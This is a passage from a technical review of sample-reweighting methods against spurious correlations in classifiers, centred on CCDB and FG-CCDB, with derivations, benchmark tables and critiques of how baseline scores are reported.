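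If two continuous features follow a joint Gaussian distribution with a correlation of 0.5 or more, SRDO's exact weights have infinite variance, and the effective sample size as a share of the data approaches zero as the dataset grows. Matching each class to the marginal doesn't require removing correlations between features. Webbed feet and flat bills can stay correlated, as long as the correlation is the same in every class.

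In the error bound that Xu and colleagues derived for finite data, the number of examples required grows in proportion to the largest weight. The bound also has a term for errors in the weights, which more training examples reduce only if they improve the weights. In simulations with 10,000 examples and ten features, five of them stable, DWR and SRDO still found the stable features more reliably than eight standard feature-selection methods. All the methods did worse as the spurious correlation became stronger, and DWR failed when that correlation was strong and the true relation was a small neural network.

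*Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* (2022) combines reweighting with a sparsity constraint, which favours models that use few features. This method, sparse variable independence (SVI), is meant to limit both the dependence that imperfect weights leave between stable and unstable features and the extra variance from unnecessarily decorrelating the stable features from one another. SVI alternates between selecting features and learning weights, and unlike DWR and SRDO, it uses the outcome labels to do so. Yu, Li and colleagues write in *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* (2025) that SVI is slow, because its steps can't run in parallel, and that it assumes the unstable features are not strongly correlated with one another.

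Their own, simpler remedy is to run the same weighting method ten times from different random starting points and average the ten sets of weights. This works because many different sets of weights can remove the same correlations. For a version of DWR that also sets the weighted means to zero, Yu and colleagues proved that any average of exact solutions is another exact solution. If one run gives an example a very large weight and the others don't, the average is less extreme. The benefit levelled off after about ten sets.

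The table gives the average prediction error across test environments in their simulations. Arrows show the change from averaging. The stable features were strongly correlated in all three settings (0.9 before the selection step that creates the spurious correlation).

| Method | Mostly linear, 1,000 examples | Mostly linear, 15,000 examples | Nonlinear, 25,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.393 | 0.382 | 0.249 |
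| *Just Train Twice* | 0.489 | 0.410 | 0.167 |
| DWR | 0.600 → 0.507 | 0.391 → 0.375 | – |
| SRDO | 0.405 → 0.392 | 0.428 → 0.418 | 0.231 → 0.151 |
| SVI | 0.376 → 0.359 | 0.409 → 0.340 | 0.126 → 0.109 |

With 1,000 examples, DWR was much worse than using no weights, and averaging recovered less than half of the difference. SRDO had about the same average error as no weights, but its error varied less between environments (a standard deviation of 0.034, compared with 0.057). More data helped DWR but not SRDO, so SRDO's problem may be in estimating the density ratio rather than in the number of examples. Averaging improved every entry, but the size of some gains is uncertain because Yu and colleagues list the nonlinear setting twice, with 0.109 for averaged SVI in the first list and 0.121 in the second.

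Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, consider global decorrelation statistically difficult, and often computationally infeasible, when many features are correlated. They instead decorrelate one feature at a time from the rest, for example whenever a decision tree evaluates a split on it. Their main setting is a minimum effective sample size. A high minimum keeps the weights nearly equal and favours accurate prediction, while a low one removes more of the correlation. CCDB's clipping limit involves a similar trade-off, but it limits the ratio between weights directly and the effective sample size only indirectly.

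### Weighting up a model's errors

Other global methods start from a biased model's mistakes. *Just Train Twice* applies a fixed multiplier to the weight of every example that its first classifier misclassified. The user has to choose both this multiplier and how long to train the first classifier. If the errors on Waterbirds were exactly the 240 bias-conflicting images, a multiplier of 19 would give land and water backgrounds equal weight in each class. A multiplier of 100 would give the bias-conflicting images 84% of each class's weight and reverse the shortcut. The method has no target distribution that would favour 19 over 100, which helps explain why its results depend so much on group labels in the validation set.

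*Learning from Failure* trains a biased and a debiased network side by side. The biased one uses generalised cross-entropy,

$$\ell_{\mathrm{GCE}}=\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, this multiplies each example's gradient by $p^q$. With $q=0.5$, an example at $p=0.9$ gets three times the multiplier of one at $p=0.1$, so the network concentrates on what it already finds easy. The debiased network then weights each example by

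$$\frac{\ell_{\text{biased}}}{\ell_{\text{biased}}+\ell_{\text{debiased}}}.$$

The weight is close to 1 if only the biased network does poorly on the example, and close to 0 if only the debiased one does. The setting to tune is $q$, which controls how biased the first network becomes.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Disagreement Probability*, derived their weights from an explicit goal. Their method, DPR, tries to minimise the higher of two average losses, one over all bias-aligned examples and the other over all bias-conflicting ones. They assume that the bias-conflicting loss is higher, so only that loss matters, and each example's weight should be proportional to the probability that it is bias-conflicting. They estimate this probability with a biased model and sample each example in proportion to

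$$1-p_{\text{bias}}(y|x).$$

Taken literally, the goal would give bias-aligned examples no weight and reverse the shortcut, but the estimated probabilities can prevent this. Suppose there are two classes, and the biased model uses only the background and is perfectly calibrated, meaning its probabilities match the real frequencies. If a share $p$ of the birds on land are landbirds, their total weight is proportional to $p(1-p)$, and that of the waterbirds on land is proportional to $(1-p)p$. These weights are equal, so the background carries no information about the label. On Waterbirds, both classes would end up with 26% land and 74% water, the mix that keeps the largest effective sample size.

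This balance is sensitive to the temperature $\tau$, which divides the biased model's scores before DPR turns them into probabilities. Suppose the scores favour the class that matches the background by 3 points in every image. Waterbirds on land would then have 52% of their class's weight at $\tau=1$, 19% at $\tau=2$ and 96% at $\tau=0.5$. Han and colleagues note that the probabilities should be calibrated, but GCE is designed to make the biased model more extreme, so both $q$ and $\tau$ affect the balance.

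DPR's weights also fail to balance the data when there are more than two classes. If each of ten colours matches its usual digit 95% of the time, guessing the digit from its colour would be right 49% of the time under DPR's weights, compared with 10% after exact matching.

DPR's accuracy depends on the second network's starting point as well as the sampling weights. On coloured MNIST with 0.5% bias-conflicting images, training a new network on resampled data reached 66.1% accuracy, and adding GCE and data augmentation raised this only to 66.5%. Starting the second network from the biased model instead reached 89.1% without these additions and 97.5% with both. Han and colleagues chose this starting point because the biased model has a higher loss on bias-conflicting examples, as their derivation assumes. It may also help because the network can already classify the bias-aligned images, so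 it needs less further training on them.

MAPLE chooses weights by their result. Zhao and colleagues describe it as using a validation set with group labels to make training focus on the worst group. This means solving one problem inside another:

$$\min_w\ L_{\text{val}}(\theta^*(w)),\qquad \theta^*(w)=\arg\min_\theta\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

The inner problem trains a model on the weighted data, and the outer problem adjusts the weights to improve that model on the validation set. MAPLE needs no biased model, but someone has to choose the validation loss, and the quality of the annotated validation set limits the quality of the weights.

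In *Latent Score-Based Reweighting for Robust Classification on Imbalanced Tabular Data*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that giving more weight to misclassified examples doesn't balance the overall distribution of the features. They estimate how densely examples are packed in each region of the data and give more weight to those in sparse regions. Pictures of waterbirds on land probably lie in sparse regions, but so do blurred pictures and pictures of unusual species. Their method would raise the weight of all of these, whether or not they conflict with a shortcut.

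### REPAIR and the CCDB objective

Among global methods, REPAIR has the objective closest to CCDB's. Li and Vasconcelos (2019), in *REPAIR*, measure how strongly a dataset favours a chosen representation $Z$ by

$$\frac{I(Z;Y)}{H(Y)}=1-\frac{H(Y|Z)}{H(Y)},$$

which is the share of the uncertainty about the label that the representation removes. CCDB minimises $I(z_s;y)-H(y)$, so the two objectives differ in dividing by the label's entropy or subtracting it.

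REPAIR and CCDB treat class sizes differently. In Waterbirds, the background removes 0.54 of the 0.78 bits of uncertainty about the label, which gives a REPAIR score of 0.69. Equalising the class sizes without changing the mix of backgrounds within each class raises the score slightly, to 0.71. The same change improves CCDB's objective by lowering it from −0.24 to −0.29. Once the background carries no information about the label, REPAIR's score is zero for any class sizes, while CCDB's objective is still lowest when the classes are equal in size.

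REPAIR estimates $H(Y|Z)$ by training a linear classifier to predict the label from $Z$, while changing the example weights to make this harder. Each weight lies between 0 and 1, with no constraint on the total for each class. A linear classifier can do no better than guessing from the class frequencies exactly when all classes have the same weighted mean, so REPAIR stops once the means match. CCDB also matches the covariances. Neither would detect the brightness shortcut from the earlier example.

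REPAIR doesn't need a biased model, but someone has to choose the representation. For coloured MNIST, Li and Vasconcelos used the colour values. For videos of human actions, they used features of single frames, because many actions can be recognised without any movement, for example from a swimming pool or a pool table. Removing the lowest-weighted videos from one collection, Kinetics, slightly improved how well a model trained on it recognised the same actions in another, HMDB51. Mean average precision rose from 61.5% with all the training videos to between 63.1% and 63.5% when 75%, 50% or 25% of them were kept.

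After REPAIR had learned weights for coloured MNIST, keeping the highest-weighted half of the whole dataset reduced the colour bias more than keeping the highest-weighted half of each class when that bias was strong. This is some evidence for global selection, although the weights had been learned globally in both cases.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What the weights aim for | Uses labels for the weights? | Needs a biased model? | If features mix core and shortcut | Main risk with little data |
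|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWR, SRDO, StableNet | All features independent | No | No | Can leave the shortcut in place | Every correlated pair costs data |
| *Just Train Twice*, *Learning from Failure* | More weight on errors, no fixed target | Yes | Yes | Uses predictions or losses, not features | Memorising a few examples |
| DPR | Equal loss on aligned and conflicting examples | Yes | Yes | Uses predictions, not features | Poorly calibrated probabilities |
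| MAPLE | Low loss on an annotated validation set | Yes | No | Uses losses, not features | Small validation groups |
| REPAIR | Chosen features don't predict the label | Yes | No, but a person chooses the features | Can remove core information too | Overfitted linear classifier |
| CCDB | Every class matches the marginal | Yes | Yes | Can remove core information too | Large weights on a few examples |
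| FG-CCDB | Every class matches the marginal | Yes | Yes | Uses predictions, not features | Very small cells |

Mixed features also affect the methods that use predictions, because the biased model's errors then include birds that are simply hard to recognise.

### Three toy datasets

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the difference between CCDB and stable learning with three small datasets, each with two classes and two features.

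In one setting, the core feature and the shortcut lie on separate axes, and the shortcut matches the class in 90% of examples. Ordinary training puts the decision boundary too close to the minority examples, where the shortcut doesn't match the class. Both CCDB and stable learning give these examples more weight, and the boundary then depends only on the core feature.

In another case, the shortcut and the class are already unrelated. Ordinary training and CCDB both find the right boundary, although CCDB still gives more weight to examples near it. If the features were independent, stable learning would have nothing to correct and could keep the full effective sample size.

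The remaining dataset has the same 90% correlation, but each axis is a mixture of the core feature and the shortcut, and the two mixtures are independent of each other. Stable learning fails here, and the boundary stays near the minority examples. CCDB still finds those examples and corrects the boundary.

A small calculation shows why. Let the core feature $c$ and the shortcut $s$ each be $+1$ or $-1$, let $c$ determine the class, and let them agree in 90% of examples. Their covariance is 0.8, and DWR can remove it by giving the conflicting examples half of the weight. Now replace the two features with the mixtures

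$$a=\frac{c+s}{\sqrt2},\qquad b=\frac{c-s}{\sqrt2}.$$

The covariance of $a$ and $b$ is half the difference between the variances of $c$ and $s$, which is zero. Equal weights therefore already satisfy DWR's objective, even though the shortcut is as strong as before.

The mixtures are just the original axes rotated by 45 degrees (with one axis flipped). This doesn't change the distance between any two points, so it doesn't change the Wasserstein distance either. If the conflicting examples have a share $p$ of their class's weight, the squared distance from the marginal is

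$$4-4\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

with either pair of features. It falls from 2.8 at $p=0.1$ to its minimum of 2 at $p=0.5$, where the shortcut no longer predicts the class. It can't reach zero because the core feature separates the classes completely.

CCDB's advantage here depends on the mixture being a rotation. If the values of $a$ were twice as large, the distance would be smallest at about $p=0.68$, and the weights would overcorrect. The example also omits variation in the core feature within a class, which would affect CCDB's weights too.

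The example is a serious problem for decorrelating fixed features, because the axes of a deep network's features have no particular meaning. It is weaker evidence against StableNet, which keeps changing the network while it learns the sample weights, so the features may become less entangled. Zhao and colleagues argue that in practice the features stay too entangled for decorrelation to separate core from spurious factors.

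### What direct comparisons exist

The benchmark tables in the CCDB paper compare CCDB with ERM, Group DRO, *Just Train Twice*, *Learning from Failure* and several other methods, but not with any stable learning method. The claim that CCDB improves on stable learning is therefore supported only by argument and the toy data. Zhang and colleagues reported that StableNet outperformed its competitors on PACS, VLCS, MNIST-M and NICO, but Zhao and colleagues used five different datasets.

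Yu and colleagues compared stable learning with an error-based method, *Just Train Twice*, on the same simulated data, but not with an intra-class method. Neither approach was consistently better. *Just Train Twice* did better than DWR with 1,000 examples and worse with 15,000. In the nonlinear setting, it did better than SRDO but worse than SVI and than SRDO with averaged weights. These are regression problems with ready-made features, where SVI's sparsity constraint can drop an unstable feature completely. An image classifier has no such list of features, so the ranking could be different on Waterbirds.

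## What the benchmark results show

Zhao and colleagues tested CCDB on five datasets, and Zhao and Zhang added UrbanCars when they tested FG-CCDB. Neither method uses group labels in training or validation. The main scores are averages over five runs with different random seeds. The classifier is a small network with three hidden layers for coloured MNIST, ResNet-18 for corrupted CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 for Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT for CivilComments. Both ResNets were pretrained on ImageNet, and BERT was pretrained on books and Wikipedia.

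### The two-class datasets

The table lists the worst-group accuracies that Zhao and Zhang report. SELF retrains the last layer on examples that a first model gets wrong or on which two versions of that model disagree. uLA uses a biased network's predictions to adjust the class scores during training.

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% | 73.7% |
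| DFR | small balanced set | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| SELF | validation | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% |
| *Just Train Twice* | validation | 86.0% | 81.1% | 64.3% |
| ERM | none | 72.6% | 47.2% | 66.7% |
| uLA | none | 86.1% | 86.5% | – |
| XRM | none | 86.1% | 88.5% | 70.1% |
| CCDB | none | 90.5% | 85.3% | 75.0% |
| FG-CCDB | none | 90.6% | 89.2% | 78.5% |

CCDB beats uLA and XRM by more than four points on Waterbirds, and beats XRM by almost five on CivilComments. On CelebA it is three points behind XRM and about level with uLA, whose results there have a standard deviation of 3.7 points. In the abstract of their December 2025 preprint, Zhao and colleagues wrote that CCDB "consistently delivers state-of-the-art performance", but their CelebA results contradict this. In the abstract of the ICML 2026 version, they instead wrote "strong overall performance", which is fairer.

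FG-CCDB removes the weakness on CelebA, but its lead there is small in absolute terms. If the 180 blond men in the test set are the worst group for every method, FG-CCDB classifies about seven more of them correctly than CCDB and about one more than XRM. With so few photographs, the sampling error is about 2.3 points, far larger than the 0.2 to 0.3 point standard deviations across seeds. On Waterbirds, CCDB and FG-CCDB differ by less than one image. The difference on CivilComments is more reliable because even the smallest test group has 6,455 comments.

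It is less clear that finer matching caused these improvements. CCDB's final classifier trains for 2,000 steps on Waterbirds and CelebA, while the 2025 preprint on FG-CCDB lists 5,000 steps for every dataset. FG-CCDB also selects models by worst-class accuracy, which is more sensitive to the blond class than CCDB's selection rule. On CivilComments, CCDB makes ten passes through the data. If FG-CCDB uses the same batch size of 16, its 5,000 steps cover less than a third of one pass, so the network would have less time to fit every comment, at which point the weights lose their effect.

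The tables also omit ERM with equal class sizes, which would be a useful control. Zhao and Zhang attribute the good results on CivilComments to stronger weights for minority groups, but equalising class sizes alone would raise the weight of both small groups in that dataset. Without this control, we can't tell how much of the rise from 66.7% to 78.5% comes from intra-class reweighting.

### The loss in average accuracy

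Higher worst-group accuracy usually comes with lower average accuracy:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.3% | 95.6% | 81.6% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 92.9% | 84.2% |
| CCDB | 92.6% | 90.1% | 83.6% |
| FG-CCDB | 92.5% | 89.7% | 87.0% |

The loss in average accuracy is clearest on CelebA. Taken at face value, these figures mean that FG-CCDB classifies about 76 more blond men correctly than ERM does but makes nearly 1,200 more mistakes over the whole test set of 19,962 photographs. Group DRO has almost the same worst-group accuracy as FG-CCDB and loses only about half as much average accuracy. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on where people will use the classifier and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

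These averages may not all measure the same thing. The column heading suggests accuracy on data distributed like the training set, but Zhao and colleagues write that they report "group-balanced test accuracy", in which every group counts equally. ERM's 97.3% on Waterbirds is not group-balanced, since its group-balanced average would be about 85.4%. CCDB's 92.6% is therefore a loss of about five points if it is weighted like the training set, or a gain of about seven if it is group-balanced. The choice matters less for FG-CCDB on CelebA, where the worst group is at 89.2% and the average is 89.7%. Even if that average is group-balanced, no group can be above about 91.2%, so the loss against ERM is at least four points.

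The table's average accuracy for ERM on CivilComments, 81.6%, looks wrong for a different reason. Labelling every comment in the test set non-toxic would be 88.6% accurate. Li and colleagues report that ERM scores 92.3% on average and 57.1% on the worst group. FG-CCDB's apparent gain in average accuracy on this dataset is therefore probably due to an incorrect baseline.

### Ten classes and strong shortcuts

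On coloured MNIST and corrupted CIFAR-10, the scores are average accuracies on a test set without the bias. The percentages in the header are the shares of training images that conflict with the bias. Logit correction (LC) uses a biased network to adjust the class scores and needs group labels for validation.

| Method | MNIST, 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | CIFAR-10, 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
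| ERM | 35.2 | 52.1 | 65.9 | 82.2 | 23.1 | 25.8 | 30.1 | 39.4 |
| Group DRO | 63.1 | 68.8 | 76.3 | 84.2 | 33.4 | 38.3 | 45.8 | 57.3 |
| LC | 71.3 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 34.6 | 37.3 | 47.8 | 54.6 |
| uLA | 75.1 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 92.8 | 34.4 | 62.5 | 63.9 | 74.5 |
| CCDB | 83.2 | 88.0 | 91.0 | 96.4 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 67.8 | 74.6 |
| FG-CCDB | 89.0 | 94.9 | 96.2 | 98.2 | 55.3 | 64.7 | 71.7 | 78.1 |

The coloured MNIST results are some of the best evidence for both methods. The differences are large at every level of bias, and the classifier has no pretraining that could account for them. FG-CCDB is five to seven points ahead of CCDB when at most 2% of the images are conflicting. A gap is expected at these levels because CCDB's clipping leaves much of the colour shortcut in the weighted data, while FG-CCDB has no such limit.

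Group DRO does much worse here even though it has the true group labels. With 0.5% conflicting images, an MNIST-sized training set of 60,000 would contain about 300 of them spread over 90 groups, or three or four per group. A loss estimated from so few images is very noisy, and Group DRO stops giving a group extra weight once the network has memorised its images. Group DRO also aims to improve the worst group, while the score here is an average over all groups.

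The group labels are unlikely to explain Group DRO's poor results, since FG-CCDB did well with the same labels. LC and uLA also beat Group DRO on coloured MNIST at every level, even though they don't use group labels in training. Group DRO is therefore a poor upper bound for ten-class problems, and beating it is less impressive than the label column suggests.

Pretraining makes the Corrupted CIFAR-10 results harder to interpret. Zhao and Zhang describe uLA's self-supervised pretraining as resource-consuming, but their own ResNet-18 is pretrained on ImageNet, which has over a million labelled photographs, including many of cats, dogs, ships and lorries like those in CIFAR-10. The older baselines seem not to have had this advantage. Pretraining may not fully explain the results, though. When Zhao and Zhang ran Group DRO with predicted labels, it reached 55.7% at the 5% level, close to the 57.3%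 from earlier work. If they used the pretrained network for that run, pretraining alone did little for Group DRO. An ERM run from the same pretrained network would show how much pretraining contributes on its own.

CCDB's lead over uLA on this dataset is also uneven. It is 21 points when 0.5% of the images are conflicting, but less than one point at 1% and at 5%. The large lead comes mostly from uLA's score dropping from 62.5% to 34.4% when the share falls from 1% to 0.5%.

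### Two shortcuts at once

UrbanCars has two shortcuts, the background and a second object. The usual measure is the gap between accuracy on data like the training set and accuracy when one or both shortcuts conflict with the class. DDB has the smallest gaps in Zhao and Zhang's comparison. It trains its biased model on images that a diffusion model generates to follow the shortcuts. Adding each gap back to the starting accuracy gives a different impression:

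| Method | Like training data | Only background conflicts | Only object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| *Just Train Twice* | 95.9% | 87.8% | 82.6% | 55.8% |
| Group DRO | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| DDB | 86.4% | 84.5% | 85.9% | 86.3% |
| FG-CCDB | 93.0% | 88.8% | 85.6% | 88.1% |

DDB's gaps are small partly because it starts from a low accuracy. FG-CCDB classifies more images correctly in three of the four columns and about as many in the fourth. These figures support a stronger claim than Zhao and Zhang's, which is that FG-CCDB has the best balance between accuracy and gaps. However, Zhao and Zhang give no standard deviations for this dataset, so differences of one or two points may not be meaningful.

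Unusually, FG-CCDB does worse on images where only the object conflicts than on images where both shortcuts conflict. This fits the expectation that its biased model is more likely to miss images where only one shortcut conflicts. Only the object conflicts in about 380 training images.

The choice of pretrained network can matter as much as the debiasing method. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) trained plain linear classifiers on UrbanCars with features from large frozen networks. Without debiasing, worst-case accuracy across both shortcuts was 38.7% with CLIP features and 80.7% with DINOv3 features. The paper's debiasing method added 45 points for CLIP but only three for DINOv3. These results come from single runs and use a different measure, so they can't be ranked against those in the table above. It is unclear how much CCDB or FG-CCDB would add to a newer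 network, since all their published results use ResNets, BERT or a small custom network.

### Evidence that the features changed

In the correlation check by Zhao and colleagues, most feature dimensions switched from correlating with the shortcut to correlating with the label after CCDB. This is good evidence that the new features encode more about the bird and less about the background. But any successful debiasing method should produce the same switch, so this result doesn't show that matching the distributions caused it.

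Zhao and Zhang added an intermediate step to this check, applying FG-CCDB's weights to the biased model's features before training the final classifier. Correlation with the shortcut fell and correlation with the label rose, and both changes grew after training.

The intermediate step should be the most direct test of the weights, because nothing else has changed, but the result doesn't fit the theory well. A feature that measures only the background is perfectly correlated with the background whatever the weights are, so the fall in that correlation suggests that the biased features also contain information about the bird. The rise in correlation with the label is harder to explain, because a background feature should have no correlation with the label if every class has the same mix of backgrounds. The weights may overcorrect and reverse the shortcut, as FG-CCDB's printed formula would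 on two-class datasets. A reversed shortcut predicts the label just as well as the original one, and the two would look the same in a plot that ignores the sign of the correlation.

The attention maps are weaker evidence, because a few selected pictures can't show which features a classifier depends on. Zhao and colleagues used xGradCAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. In their examples, it highlights the background or details of the face for ERM, and the bird or the hair for CCDB. Li and colleagues made similar maps for their own method, NSF, and found the opposite on CelebA, with the hair highlighted for ERM and the face for NSF. NSF's worst-group accuracy on CelebA is 84.3%, only a point below CCDB's, so the two methods perform about equally well even though their maps highlight different parts of the photograph.

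The ablations of γ and the clipping limit T are more informative about the mechanism, because Zhao and colleagues changed one step of the method and worst-group accuracy changed with it.

### Where the baseline scores come from

Most of the baseline scores come from earlier papers, not new runs. On the ten-class datasets, the scores for ERM, Group DRO, *Learning from Failure*, LC and uLA match previously published figures to the second decimal place. Some have been copied more than once, and Group DRO's go back to the paper that introduced LC. Reusing scores is common practice. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) also combines scores from a shared benchmark suite with scores from original papers, but it marks which are which.

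Copying baseline scores matters because the same method can score very differently in different papers. For ERM on Waterbirds, Zhao and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 72.6%. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, measured 73.2% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reports 57.3% from a single run. CCDB's improvement over ERM could therefore be from 17 to 33 points, depending on the baseline, so its absolute score is more useful than the size of the improvement.

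The columns that show which methods use group labels are not always reliable. Li and colleagues list *Just Train Twice* as using none, with a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% on CelebA, but Liu and colleagues obtained that score by tuning on validation group labels. According to figures that Luo and colleagues quote, without those labels the score falls to 40.6%, and that of *Learning from Failure* falls from 77.2% to 24.4%. CCDB's 85.3% without group labels is therefore much more impressive than its place in the main table suggests.

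Some datasets also exist in several versions under one name. Coloured MNIST has ten classes in the CCDB experiments, five in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), and two in the experiments by Jo and colleagues (digits below five and the rest). Zhao and colleagues use a four-group version of CivilComments, but some of the baselines they list may come from the sixteen-group version. *Just Train Twice* scores 64.3% in their table and 69.3% in Li and colleagues' table, while DFR scores 70.1% in both. The claim that CCDB and FG-CCDB beat fully supervised methods by a large margin on CivilComments is therefore uncertain.

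### Later methods and independent tests

At least one other method without group labels, NSF, scores higher than FG-CCDB on two of the three main datasets. NSF finds the examples that lie closer to another class's average than to their own, uses them to estimate what each class would look like without the shortcut, and adjusts the features and classifier to match. Over ten seeds it reached 91.1% on Waterbirds, 84.3% on CelebA and 79.5% on CivilComments. FG-CCDB is half a point behind on Waterbirds, a point behind on CivilComments and five points ahead on CelebA. But Li and colleagues learn NSF's adjustment from validation data, and the Waterbirds validation set has balanced backgrounds. Their CivilComments groups may also differ from those Zhao and Zhang used for FG-CCDB.

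SAGE does not use the benchmarks' validation data, so it gains no advantage from a balanced validation set. It groups similar images within each class, generates new pictures for the rare groups with a diffusion model, and retrains the last layer on a balanced set of generated images. Its worst-group accuracy is 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA, about the same as CCDB's. It depends on CLIP and Stable Diffusion, both pretrained on very large collections of images, which would be a drawback in specialised fields that such collections cover poorly. Luo and colleagues report that SAGE beats the best methods without group labels by up to 7.7 points, but their comparison omits CCDB, FG-CCDB and XRM's 88.5% on CelebA. Among methods that use group labels only for validation, POTER scores slightly higher than FG-CCDB on both datasets.

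CelebA is a better test than Waterbirds of whether a method works without group labels. Hill and colleagues note that Waterbirds is the only one of their four datasets whose held-out data is distributed differently from its training data. FG-CCDB's 89.2% on CelebA is therefore more impressive than its 90.6% on Waterbirds, even though CelebA has few blond men.

Independent tests would be especially useful because CCDB and FG-CCDB come from the same small group of researchers, and the later paper reuses the earlier paper's CCDB scores. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* compares its method with eight others, but neither CCDB nor FG-CCDB is among them. Delzer and Bender reran Group DRO, DFR and several newer methods with little data, a very strong shortcut and a validation set as biased as the training set, but they did not test CCDB or FG-CCDB.
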